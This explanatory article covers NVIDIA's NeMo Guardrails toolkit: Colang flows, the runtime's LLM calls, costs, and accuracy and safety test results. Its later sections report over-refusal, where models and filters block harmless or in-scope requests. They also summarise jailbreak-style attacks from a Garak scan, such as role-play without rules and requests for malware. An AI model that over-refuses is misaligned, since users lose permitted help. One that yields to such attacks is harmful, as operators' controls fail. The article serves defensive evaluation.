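# NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: specifying chatbot behaviour in natural language, and its limits as conversation logic grows

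## What is NeMo Guardrails, and why would a developer use it?

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for controlling what a chatbot says and does. The chip maker NVIDIA released it in 2023 for developers who build chatbots on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that generates a reply to the text it receives. The developer describes how conversations may go in a mixture of English phrases and Python-like code. While the chatbot runs, a program between the user and the model applies that description. NVIDIA calls each constraint a rail. For example, a rail can make the chatbot refuse to discuss politics or follow the steps of a procedure in a fixed order.

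The toolkit is free under the Apache 2.0 licence. It is still in active development, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list new features in version 0.22.0. Other companies build on it too. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026), a tutorial from the software company Red Hat, puts the toolkit in front of an existing assistant without changing the assistant's code.

### Where a system prompt stops

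Developers usually turn a general-purpose LLM into, say, a bank's assistant by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the conversation in the model's input. These might include "You work for this bank," "Answer questions about cards and accounts," "Be polite," and "Give no investment advice." The model generates its reply from the system prompt and the conversation that follows. If the customer's message conflicts with the system prompt, the model is supposed to follow the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users interpret these instructions, gives the example of a model that should refuse to make a picture of Mario and Luigi because its system prompt forbids copyrighted content.

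These prompts can get long. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) examined 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors. They describe the system prompt as a product team's main means of control. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. By a rough automatic count, over half the words in the whole collection dealt with tools and protocols, and only about 5% with safety policy.

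But nothing outside the model enforces any of this. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) write in *SyRuP* that models follow system prompts only implicitly, by picking up the instructions from their input, which may not be enough when the prompt is complex.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how often system prompts fail at the simplest demand, keeping an assistant on topic. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt spelled out what the assistant should and should not handle and gave it a stock reply for everything else. They then asked every assistant 3,351 general-knowledge exam questions that it should have turned away. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of them, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Some smaller models refused far fewer, with Llama-3.1 (8B) at 25.5% and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.9%. GPT-4o mini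 refused nearly all the exam questions, but also about a third of the questions it was there to answer. Disguising the exam questions as on-topic requests lowered GPT-5's refusal rate to 63.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 95%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced the best of them, but the differences between them still matter for a developer's choice. A developer running a small, cheap model may badly need extra software to keep a chatbot on topic, while one who can afford a flagship model has little need of it for that purpose alone.

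Businesses also have requirements that are harder to meet than staying on topic. A bank may need its assistant to always verify a customer's identity before discussing an account, and NVIDIA gives authentication as an example of a standard procedure that the toolkit can enforce. LLMs also make up plausible facts, and some users try to trick them into harmful replies, known as jailbreaking. Etikala, a practitioner, points out that an assistant can follow its system prompt and answer questions in its field but still not be safe to put in front of users.

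### What a wrong answer cost Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why a company should care what its chatbot tells customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Relying on this, Moffatt bought two flights. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada declined to pay.

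Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers have no duty to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

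The chatbot in this case probably wasn't an LLM, though people often cite the case as an example of an LLM inventing a policy. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that, according to an Air Canada spokesperson, the company developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The ruling is good evidence that a company can be liable for what its chatbot says, but it doesn't show how often LLMs make things up.

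### The older way to build a chatbot

Before LLMs, developers of task-oriented chatbots (those that complete a job, such as a booking) mostly used a two-part design. When a customer types "a table for four on Friday" to a restaurant's chatbot, a language-understanding component assigns the message an intent from a fixed list, in this case "book table". It also extracts the slots, or details the task requires, that appear in the message (party size four, day Friday). A dialogue manager then records what the customer has said and what is still missing, which together are called the dialogue state. Because the time is missing, the manager selects "What time would you like?" from a list of prewritten replies.

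In *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that presented NVIDIA's toolkit, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) credit this design with tight control. A designer fixes the intents, states and replies, so the chatbot can say only what someone has approved, though an approved reply may be wrong or out of date. But the design is rigid. If the customer asks whether the terrace is heated and no intent covers terraces, the chatbot can't give a useful answer until somebody adds the intent, example phrasings, a place in the dialogue and a reply. Rebedea and colleagues count this work as the approach's other main weakness.

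### NVIDIA's proposal

An LLM has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it can talk about the terrace but also about anything else. Rebedea and colleagues proposed using the LLM to understand users and word replies, with something like the old dialogue manager around it. Their runtime, the program that reads and applies the developer's description, acts as a proxy between the user and the LLM. It receives the user's message and determines what to send to the model and what to send back to the user.

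The developer writes the description in Colang, a language NVIDIA created for the purpose. Instead of intents, Colang uses canonical forms, which are short English phrases that stand for the meaning of a message, such as "ask about card fees". The developer supplies some of these along with examples, and the LLM can write a new phrase for a message that fits none of them. Flows set out what the bot should do in response to the user. If a flow covers the situation, the runtime takes the next step from it. Otherwise, the LLM proposes a step, guided by the existing flows. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel service with a flow for booking bus tickets, where the LLM should come up with a similar flow for a customer who wants a flight.

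That fallback makes the system less brittle than its predecessors, but it also limits the developer's control, because the model's output again determines what the chatbot does wherever the developer hasn't specified it.

At launch, NVIDIA promised that the toolkit would work with all LLMs, including other companies', and that developers would find the rules easy to read and write. In *Right on Track*, the company's announcement, Cohen said that virtually any software developer could use it without machine learning expertise and add new rules in a few lines of code. This is believable for small rules, since a flow for answering an insult calmly takes three lines. It may not hold for a procedure with twenty steps and a dozen exceptions.

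The 2023 version normally called the LLM three times in a row for each user message, so Rebedea and colleagues put the cost and waiting time at about three times those of a plain reply.

### Programmable and embedded rails

These rails are programmable, meaning that the developer writes them outside the model and the runtime applies them during the conversation. An embedded rail, by contrast, is a constraint trained into the model itself. When a commercial model declines to help build a bomb even though no system prompt mentions bombs, it is following an embedded rail. Creating one usually takes a large set of rated example replies and a round of training, and a developer who only rents the model cannot easily change the rail. A programmable rail is a few lines in a file that the developer can read, edit and reuse with a different model.

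Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA write that their approach "is not a perfect solution" and advise developers to combine it with embedded rails, the protections trained into a model, whenever possible, especially where safety is at stake. Their test supports this advice. On a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests, gpt-3.5-turbo alone blocked 93% of the harmful ones. With NVIDIA's checks on both the user's message and the reply, it blocked close to 99%, but also wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless ones. Most of the protection therefore came from the model's training. The added checks also depended on training, because each worked by prompting a well-aligned LLM with a yes-or-no question about the text.

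They are more confident about using the toolkit for task-oriented dialogue, where nobody can train a special model for every company's procedures. They consider it workable there without extra mechanisms.

### The five kinds of rail

Cohen's announcement grouped rails by purpose into topical, safety and security rails. A topical rail, for example, might keep a customer service assistant from answering questions about the weather. NVIDIA now groups rails by the point at which they act, and *Guardrail Types* lists five types. The examples below use a hypothetical bank chatbot.

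| Rail | What it acts on | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The user's message, before the model sees it | Mask an account number in the message |
| Dialog | The course of the conversation | Require an identity check before any talk of a card limit |
| Retrieval | Passages that the software fetches from documents for the model to use | Drop a page from last year's fee schedule |
| Execution | Calls to other software, and what comes back | Stop a transfer with an invalid amount |
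| Output | The model's reply, before the user sees it | Block a promise of a refund that the bank's terms do not support |

A developer can use any mixture of these. With none at all, the toolkit simply passes messages through to the model.

The last row is the relevant one for Air Canada. To check facts, the toolkit gives an LLM a passage from the company's documents and the drafted reply, and asks whether the reply follows from the passage. Given the airline's bereavement page, this check would probably have caught the 90-day offer. In 2023 tests by Rebedea and colleagues, its verdicts were right about 80% of the time.

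Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA. Both can process one message at a time. Dialog rails must track where a conversation stands and what may come next, which makes them the most like the old dialogue manager and the hardest to write.

### Other designs

Dialog rails also set the toolkit apart from its best-known alternatives, and NVIDIA says it knows of no other guardrail toolkit that models the dialogue between user and LLM. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compares three open-source designs, using "guardrail" for any algorithm that takes in a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce risk. NeMo Guardrails matches the user's message to canonical forms and runs the conversation through flows. Guardrails AI, a separate project, checks replies against the developer's specification.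 If a reply fails, the software can send the model a corrective prompt and check the new answer. Llama Guard, from Meta, is an LLM with extra training as a safety classifier, and it sorts messages and replies into content categories that the developer has defined. Developers can combine these tools, because NVIDIA built NeMo Guardrails to run outside checkers as rails. Dong and colleagues argue that all three supply a language for rules and some example workflows, but that nobody had thoroughly studied whether developers could build a satisfactory guardrail with them.

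## How does a Colang file produce a chatbot's reply?

The 22 lines of code below give a bank's chatbot two dialog rails. The chatbot must check a customer's identity before it discusses a higher card limit, and it must turn down requests for investment advice.

```
define user ask to raise card limit
  "Can you raise my card limit?"
  "I need a higher limit on my credit card"
  "My limit is too low, please increase it"
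```

define user ask for investment advice
  "Should I buy shares now?"
  "Which fund is best for my savings?"
  "Is gold a good investment?"

define bot ask customer to log in
  "Please log in first, and then I can help with your limit."

define bot refuse investment advice
  "I can't give investment advice, but I can help with your cards."

define flow raise card limit
  user ask to raise card limit
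  $verified = execute check_identity
  if $verified
    bot ask for desired limit
  else
    bot ask customer to log in

define flow decline investment questions
  user ask for investment advice
  bot refuse investment advice
```

The file is in Colang 1.0. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* lists this version as the default while its successor, Colang 2.0, remains in beta.

### What the file contains

A Colang 1.0 file consists mainly of three kinds of block, described in NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*. A `define user` block pairs a canonical form, such as "ask to raise card limit", with a few example messages that a customer might type to mean it. Customers don't have to use the same words. A `define bot` block pairs a canonical form with the finished text of a reply. If the developer writes several versions of the reply, the runtime picks one at random.

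A `define flow` block puts messages in order. The flow for card limits starts when a customer asks for a higher limit. The runtime then executes the action `check_identity`. An action is a function that the bank's programmers write in ordinary code outside Colang, and this one might check the login system to see whether the customer has signed in. The runtime stores the result in the variable `$verified`, and the `if` line determines which branch runs.

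The canonical form "ask for desired limit" has no `define bot` block. The developer has left the wording of that question to the LLM.

A longer file would need a few more Colang 1.0 constructs. A flow can use `when` to branch on what the customer says next and `if` to branch on a variable. A developer can move a routine such as the identity check into a subflow, which other flows call with `do`. Variables are global, so every flow in the file can read or overwrite `$verified`.

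### Naming the customer's message

A logged-in customer might type, "I'm buying a sofa on Saturday and my card won't stretch to it. Can you sort that out?" A keyword search for "limit" or "raise" would miss this request because it contains neither word.

According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the runtime handles a user's message in three stages. It obtains a canonical form for the message, decides on the next step, and produces the reply. Each stage may involve a call to the LLM.

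The naming stage begins with a vector search. An embedding model, which is much smaller than an LLM, turns each example message in the file into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the customer's message, and the runtime picks the five examples whose lists are closest. By default, NVIDIA uses the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and an exact search, which compares the customer's message with every stored example.

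The bank's file has only six examples, so the search leaves out just one. A real bank might have hundreds, and sending them all to the LLM with every message would be slow and expensive.

The runtime then builds a prompt. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* shows one in full. It starts with general instructions about how the assistant behaves and a short sample conversation. It then lists the examples from the search, each with its canonical form on the line below, followed by the current conversation in the same notation. The customer's new message comes last, with no canonical form below it. The LLM continues the pattern by writing the missing line, which for the sofa message should be "ask to raise card limit".

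This requires no model training, because an LLM can learn the pattern from a few examples in its prompt. Rebedea and colleagues found that each canonical form needs at least three examples for good results.

The LLM doesn't always stop after one line. In NVIDIA's example, the user types "Hello!", and the model writes the canonical form, then the bot's next step, then a reply. The runtime keeps only the first line.

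In the 2023 version, Rebedea and colleagues made this call at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and at zero the model picks the most likely next word each time. The same prompt should therefore nearly always produce the same canonical form, even if that form is wrong.

### Choosing the next step

Once the runtime has a canonical form, it looks for a flow that continues from it. The card-limit flow begins with "ask to raise card limit", so the runtime follows that flow without calling the LLM at this stage. It runs `check_identity`, gets a positive result, takes the upper branch and arrives at `bot ask for desired limit`.

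Suppose a customer sends a message the file doesn't cover, such as "Someone took my wallet on the bus." The LLM might name this "report stolen card", but neither of the bank's flows starts with that phrase. The runtime then does another vector search for the five flows most relevant to the situation (the bank has only two) and puts them in a new prompt that asks the LLM for the next step. The LLM might follow these examples and propose asking the customer to log in, or invent a step such as "offer to block card".

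The toolkit implements this fallback as a Colang flow of its own. Without its comments, the version in NVIDIA's guide looks like this:

```
define flow generate next step
  priority 0.9

  user ...
  execute generate_next_step
```

The three dots match any user message, so the fallback applies to both the sofa message and the stolen wallet message. An ordinary flow has priority 1 unless the developer sets another number, and when two flows both have a next step for the same message, the runtime follows the one with the higher priority. The fallback has priority 0.9, so the runtime follows it only when no ordinary flow has a next step.

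Developers can override the built-in flows. A cautious bank could presumably replace this one with a flow that gives a stock apology, so that the LLM never chooses a step. But the customer with the stolen wallet would get the apology too, and the chatbot would be as rigid as one built on the older design.

### Wording the reply

`bot ask for desired limit` is still only a canonical form. If the file had a `define bot` block for it, the customer would receive the block's text word for word. Since it doesn't, the runtime searches the bot messages in the file for the closest examples and prompts the LLM to write the reply. If the developer has supplied a folder of documents, the runtime also adds relevant passages to the prompt. The reply might be, "Happy to help with that. What limit would you like?"

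Rebedea and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 or 1 for this call, so the same question may be worded differently each time. That is fine for small talk. But because the flow determines only what kind of message the bot sends, the LLM could add that increases usually take effect within an hour, whether or not this is true. If the exact words matter, the bank should write them into the file, or at least check the reply with an output rail.

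After each action or bot message, the runtime looks for another step and stops if there isn't one. The card-limit flow ends by asking about the new limit, so the runtime waits for the customer. If the customer answers "3,000 pounds", the process starts again at the naming stage, but the file has no flow for that answer, so the LLM has to propose what happens next. To handle even this simple request properly, the developer would have to add the customer's answer, a check on the amount, and an action that changes the limit.

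### The stream of events

The runtime treats each of these happenings as an event, whether it is a customer's message, a newly written canonical form or the result of an action. Flows wait for particular events and produce new ones. The table traces the sofa message through the runtime, omitting events that only report the end of the toolkit's own steps.

| Event | What it carries | What determines it |
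| --- | --- | --- |
| `UtteranceUserActionFinished` | The message about the sofa | The customer |
| `StartInternalSystemAction` | `generate_user_intent` | Built-in flow |
| `UserIntent` | "ask to raise card limit" | **The LLM** |
| `StartInternalSystemAction` | `check_identity` | The bank's flow |
| `InternalSystemActionFinished` | The result: identity confirmed | The bank's own code |
| `BotIntent` | "ask for desired limit" | The bank's flow |
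| `StartInternalSystemAction` | `generate_bot_message` | Built-in flow |
| `StartUtteranceBotAction` | "Happy to help with that. What limit would you like?" | **The LLM** |
| `Listen` | Nothing; the runtime waits for the customer | The runtime |

The LLM determines only two of these events, the canonical form and the final wording. The vector searches, flow matching and `if` branch always give the same result for the same input. For the stolen wallet, the LLM would also determine the `BotIntent` event, and the developer would influence the reply only through the examples in the prompt.

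The built-in flow that produces the wording has a priority of 100, far above every other flow. So when any flow selects a bot message, the runtime turns it into text before doing anything else.

Because flows can react to any event, a developer can insert checks at particular points in a conversation. In an example from NVIDIA, a chatbot answers questions about a report, and a flow runs a fact-checking action after each of these answers. If the action returns a score below 0.5, the flow removes the answer and the bot tells the user that it doesn't know.

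### When the LLM writes the wrong name

Whenever the runtime receives "ask to raise card limit" as the start of a request, it runs the bank's `check_identity`. But the LLM has to write that phrase first, and no flow can guarantee that it will.

If the LLM misclassifies the sofa message as a request for investment advice, the customer gets a refusal that makes no sense, which is annoying but does no great harm. Paraphrasing the correct intent can be worse. Suppose the LLM writes "request higher credit limit". This means the same thing as the phrase in the flow, but the wording differs, so under exact matching the flow doesn't start and the runtime prompts the LLM for the next step. The card-limit flow will be among the examples in that prompt, and the LLM may well copy it, including the identity check. It may also skip the check and ask how high the new limit should be.

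Rebedea and colleagues found this kind of variation in gpt-3.5-turbo, which produced a wider range of canonical forms than some other models, even with examples to follow. For such models, they recommend accepting a phrase that is close enough in meaning to one the developer has defined. This requires choosing a similarity threshold. A loose threshold accepts "request higher credit limit" but may also accept "ask why card limit is so low", which is a different question.

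A bank would be unwise to rely on the flow alone to keep strangers out of an account. If the function that changes the limit also checks the customer's identity, a misclassified message can confuse the conversation but cannot cause an unauthorised change.

### How canonical forms differ from intents

An older chatbot's classifier could only choose from the developer's list of intents, so it could not have produced "request higher credit limit" by accident. It could still choose the wrong intent, and it would have had to match the message about the stolen wallet to an existing intent or reply that it hadn't understood.

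Because the LLM can write a new canonical form, the toolkit can respond sensibly to a request that nobody foresaw. However, a flow can also fail to start because the LLM wrote a synonym instead of the canonical form used in the flow.

NVIDIA plays the difference down a little in its current documentation, telling developers that they can think of canonical forms as intents, except that the bot isn't restricted to the predefined list. The prompt in the same guide even includes an instruction to choose from a list, whose only entry in the example is "express greeting". Yet when the user asks this chatbot for the capital of France, the LLM labels the message "ask general question", a form that the example file doesn't define. That phrase appears in the sample conversation in the prompt, so the model probably took it from there. A developer who wants to know which names an LLM is likely to generate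 should therefore check the sample conversation as well as the Colang file.

### What the extra calls cost

The threefold cost and delay of the 2023 version came from making three LLM calls in sequence. The runtime can't make them in parallel because the prompt for the next step contains the canonical form that the LLM has just written.

How long a reply takes and how much it costs now depend heavily on how much the developer has written. NVIDIA's guide includes two measured examples with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. For "Hello!", the file had both a flow and a finished reply, so the LLM only had to name the message. This took one call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for). The question about France matched no flow and had no finished reply, so it took three calls, 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens. The last call, which wrote the answer, took 0.53 seconds and 612 tokens.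 On this one question, the user waited over three times as long as for the last call alone, much as in 2023, and the three calls used a little more than twice as many tokens.

By the same logic, the sofa message takes two calls, one to name it and one to word the question about the new limit. If the customer hadn't logged in, one call would have been enough, because the file contains the exact text of the login request. Input and output rails that prompt an LLM add further calls.

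NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*, which documents the current settings, offers two ways to cut the number of calls. Both are off by default.

In **single-call mode**, the LLM generates the canonical form, the next step and the reply in one call. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the runtime still looks first for a written flow that matches the canonical form, and uses the LLM's proposed step only if it finds none. If a matching flow leads to a message without finished text, the runtime needs one more call, because the LLM wrote its reply for its own proposed step. This mode therefore saves no calls for the sofa message, but it can replace three calls with one when no flow covers the request.

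Single-call mode makes the fallback less flexible because, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the LLM can propose only bot messages. It cannot respond to "report stolen card" by imitating the card-limit flow and running `check_identity`, as it might in the normal mode. NVIDIA recommends the mode mainly for chatbots that answer questions from documents, which seldom need to run actions. If the single call fails, the runtime goes back to separate calls unless the developer has switched that off.

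**Embeddings-only mode** removes the LLM from the naming stage. The runtime instead uses the canonical form of the closest example in the vector search. The developer can set a minimum similarity, such as the 0.75 in NVIDIA's sample configuration. If the closest example falls below it, the runtime either calls the LLM as usual or assigns a fixed canonical form. The developer might write a flow for that form that asks the customer to rephrase.

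If all other messages get one fixed canonical form, the canonical forms become a closed list again and the naming stage becomes deterministic. If every flow also ends in prewritten text, the chatbot can run without calling an LLM and is more or less the older kind of chatbot with better search.

This mode's weakness is that sentence similarity is a crude guide to what a customer wants. "Can you lower my card limit?" differs by one word from an example in the bank's file and would probably score very high against it, though the customer wants the opposite. The sofa message means the same as the file's examples but could easily score below 0.75. NVIDIA advises using the mode only with enough examples, and raising the threshold to 0.8 if the wrong flows start, though the right value varies with the model. A higher threshold would do little to prevent the error with the card limit, and it would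 send more messages like the one about the sofa to the LLM or the fixed form. Adding "ask to lower card limit" with its own examples is a better remedy, but it means more work for the developer.

For the bank's file, the number of LLM calls comes out as follows:

| Customer's message | Normal mode | Single-call mode | Embeddings-only mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher limit, customer not logged in | 1 | 1 | 0 if an example is similar enough, otherwise 1 |
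| Higher limit, customer logged in | 2 | 2 | 1 if an example is similar enough, otherwise 2 |
| Stolen wallet, no matching flow | 3 | 1 | 3, or 0 with a fixed form that has its own flow and finished reply |

The figures for embeddings-only mode assume that the LLM names any message below the threshold, except where the last row mentions a fixed form.

A developer who doesn't need to control the course of the conversation can avoid the naming and next-step calls. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, the runtime sends a message through the dialog flows only if the configuration defines at least one user message. For chatbots without dialog rails, NVIDIA has also built a faster engine, IORails, which checks messages, replies and calls to other software. IORails doesn't run Colang dialogue, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, so the bank's file still needs LLMRails,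 the older and more flexible engine.

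## How accurately does it steer single requests?

The chatbot handles a customer's message correctly if the LLM gives it the canonical form that starts the right flow or, failing that, proposes the right next step itself. Rebedea and colleagues tested this with 2023 models, and the best one reached the right next step for about five in six messages to a bank. Some models did better in 2024, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a model from 2025 or 2026.

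### NVIDIA's test of 2023

Rebedea and colleagues started from two public collections of short messages already sorted by intent. The banking collection has 77 intents, some of them very similar. For example, one covers customers who ask how long a new card takes to arrive, and another covers customers whose card hasn't come. The chit-chat collection has 76 broader intents.

The team turned each collection into a Colang application. Each intent became a canonical form with its own simple flow, and messages from the collection served as its examples. The team held back at most three messages per intent for testing, 231 in total for banking and 226 for chit-chat. In most runs, the runtime could search all the remaining messages for examples. In others, it could search only three per intent, or one, so the team could see how many examples a developer would have to supply.

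The table gives the share of test messages for which each model produced the right canonical form and the right next step. The canonical form had to match the developer's phrase word for word, except in the last row.

| Model and examples | Banking: canonical form | Banking: next step | Chit-chat: canonical form | Chit-chat: next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-davinci-003, all examples | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
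| text-davinci-003, three per intent | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| text-davinci-003, one per intent | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| llama2-13b-chat, all examples | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| falcon-7b-instruct, all examples | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all examples | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all examples, similar wording accepted | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

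OpenAI's text-davinci-003 named about 178 of the 231 banking messages correctly and got the next step right for about 14 more. In those extra cases, the LLM had presumably written a phrase that started no flow, then copied the right step from a similar flow in its prompt. The fallback therefore produces the right next step for some misnamed messages, but only a minority of them.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of examples. Going from the recommended minimum of three per canonical form to all available examples raised text-davinci-003's banking score by another 12 points. Even with the minimum, someone has to write or collect 231 example messages for a bank with 77 kinds of request.

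Small differences in the table could be due to chance. With 231 messages, a score of 0.77 can vary by about 0.05 either way, so text-davinci-003 and the much smaller llama2-13b-chat were effectively level on banking.

### Right meaning, wrong phrase

Oddly, gpt-3.5-turbo labelled only 38% of the banking messages correctly, though it was a capable model for its time. That was about half the score of falcon-7b-instruct, a small open model.

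Rebedea and colleagues then relaxed the matching. If the LLM's phrase matched none of the developer's canonical forms exactly, the test program took the most similar one, as long as the similarity was above 0.6. The score rose to 0.73. So for about 80 of the 231 messages, more than half of its apparent errors, gpt-3.5-turbo had used different words but come close enough in meaning to identify the right canonical form.

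With open-ended canonical forms, the LLM has to both understand the customer and stick to the developer's phrasing. gpt-3.5-turbo was much better at understanding the customer than at sticking to the phrasing. A developer who saw only the 0.38 score might replace the model, even though the matching rule was the larger problem.

Even with relaxed matching, gpt-3.5-turbo's score on chit-chat rose only from 0.44 to 0.56, still far below the other models in the table. Every test message belonged to an intent that had a flow, so it is also unclear how often a threshold of 0.6 would start a flow for a request that belongs to none of them.

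gpt-3.5-turbo was probably at a disadvantage because the toolkit prompts the LLM to continue a pattern, while OpenAI built that model to hold a conversation. Its sibling gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was built to continue a text, scored 0.73 on banking and 0.88 on chit-chat with exact matching, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, the current documentation of these tests. The disadvantage needn't apply to chat models in general, since Google's gemini-1.0-pro scored 0.89 on banking, also with exact matching.

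### What the test could not measure

Each test consisted of one message, and each intent had one simple flow, so the scores do not indicate how well the toolkit would handle a task with several steps.

The test also didn't measure how the LLM handles requests that no flow covers, such as a customer telling the bank's chatbot about a stolen wallet, because every message had a matching canonical form. Handling such requests is the toolkit's main advantage over older chatbots.

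NVIDIA's evaluation program counts only bot messages as next steps. It doesn't check whether a flow ran the right action, so a score of 0.83 doesn't measure how reliably flows would enforce a procedure, such as running `check_identity` in the bank's chatbot.

NVIDIA was also testing its own product. It reported no scores on the same messages for a conventional classifier or for the same LLM with a plain system prompt, so we can't tell how much Colang contributed to the 0.83. Because both collections were public, the models may have seen some of the messages in training. NVIDIA did publish the test applications and the evaluation program, which lets anyone repeat the runs.

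The test gave every intent equal weight. A real bank gets far more questions about some subjects than others, so its chatbot's overall accuracy would depend heavily on how well the LLM handles the common ones.

### The safety checks

Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation rails separately, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. By itself, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts, and the rails added only about six points. The weaker text-davinci-003 blocked 24% by itself and 97% with both rails, which also stopped 5% of the harmless prompts. Another rail checks for invented facts by asking the LLM the same question several times and comparing the answers. They tested it on 20 questions with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 flagged none of them as unanswerable, and the rail caught 70%.

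### Dialog rails with later models

The test results in NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.22.0, the current release in 2026, still date mainly from June 2023. The newest results for dialog rails are from March 2024 and cover two Google models, gemini-1.0-pro and text-bison. When similar wording was accepted, text-bison got the next step right for 94% of the banking messages, compared with about five in six for text-davinci-003. But text-bison did worse on chit-chat, scoring 78% against 90% for text-davinci-003.

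The prompt could matter as much as the model. A more compact version of the toolkit's prompt raised gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's score for banking canonical forms from 0.73 to 0.86, and text-davinci-003's from 0.77 to 0.86. On simple requests like these, a developer could use single-call mode to make fewer calls with little or no loss of accuracy. The banking next-step score fell from 0.83 to 0.81 for text-davinci-003 and rose from 0.74 to 0.83 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

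*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent check from outside NVIDIA. It built Colang chatbots for a set of task-oriented conversations and ran them with GPT-4o mini. Colang's built-in intent detection was 92.8% accurate on "global actions", responses that may be due at any point in a conversation, such as returning a greeting. This is easier than telling 77 banking requests apart. Across whole tasks, the same chatbots chose the right next action only about 60% of the time, but that figure also reflects the quality of their Colang code, which an LLM wrote.

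The strongest models of 2026 would very likely beat text-bison on the banking messages. It is less certain that they would also keep to a developer's phrasing, given gpt-3.5-turbo's result.

### Dialog rails under attack

NVIDIA has also measured dialog rails by attacking a chatbot that had them. Its *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports tests with Garak, an open-source program that sends known kinds of attack to an LLM application. The target was a sample company chatbot running on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with dialog rails that refuse unwanted topics. The run with dialog rails took place on 12 December 2023, according to its log, NVIDIA's *garak run*.

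The table shows the share of attacks that failed for four of the twelve kinds of attack. Each column adds a layer of protection to the one before it, starting with the general instructions in the prompt.

| Attack | Model alone | General instructions | Dialog rails | Moderation rails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model to play a character without rules | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
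| Drawing out confident wrong answers | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Asking for malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Extracting text from the training data | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |

Plain instructions provided most of the protection against requests for malware. Dialog rails helped most against role-playing attacks, although nearly two in five still succeeded. NVIDIA concludes that dialog rails alone give good protection, but it concedes that it didn't check whether they blocked legitimate requests, so a chatbot that refused every message would score 100% in this test.

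The advantage may have shrunk since. NVIDIA's draft update of *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* repeats the test with Llama 3.3 (70B) and sixteen kinds of attack. With dialog rails, the chatbot withstood at least 99% of attacks in ten categories and between 0% and 51% in the other six. The columns for the bare model and for general instructions look swapped, because as printed, adding instructions cuts protection against prompt injection from 100% to 10%. Whichever order is correct, dialog rails never beat the better of those two columns by more than two percentage points. If NVIDIA did swap them, the rails added almost no protection beyond the general instructions.

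### Newer tests measure filtering

Most recent tests of NeMo Guardrails measure how well it filters harmful messages and do not cover flows. In *Lattice* (2026), Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini on 652 conversations, half of them harmful. It caught 93% of the harmful ones, and 82% of the conversations it flagged were harmful. The researchers work for Distyl AI and were presenting a competing system, which scored slightly better.

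A filter looks better when tested on an even split of harmful and harmless messages than when few of the messages are harmful. On ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 messages of which 7% were harmful, NVIDIA found in early 2024 that an input check using gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct caught 85% of the harmful messages. It also blocked about a third of the harmless ones, so only 16% of the messages it blocked were harmful. Results depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the check. *Quantifying the Safety Tax* (Liu, March 2026) put 241 harmless but suspicious-sounding questions, such as how to kill a zombie process in Linux, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 behind the toolkit's checks, which blocked none of them.

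These tests also supply most of the recent figures on speed:

| Test | Model | What ran | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* | GPT-4o mini | Safety filter | 0.7 to 1.0 seconds on average |
| NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Input and output checks | 1.44 seconds per reply, against 0.91 without checks |
| Liu | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Input and output checks | 0.44 seconds more at the median |

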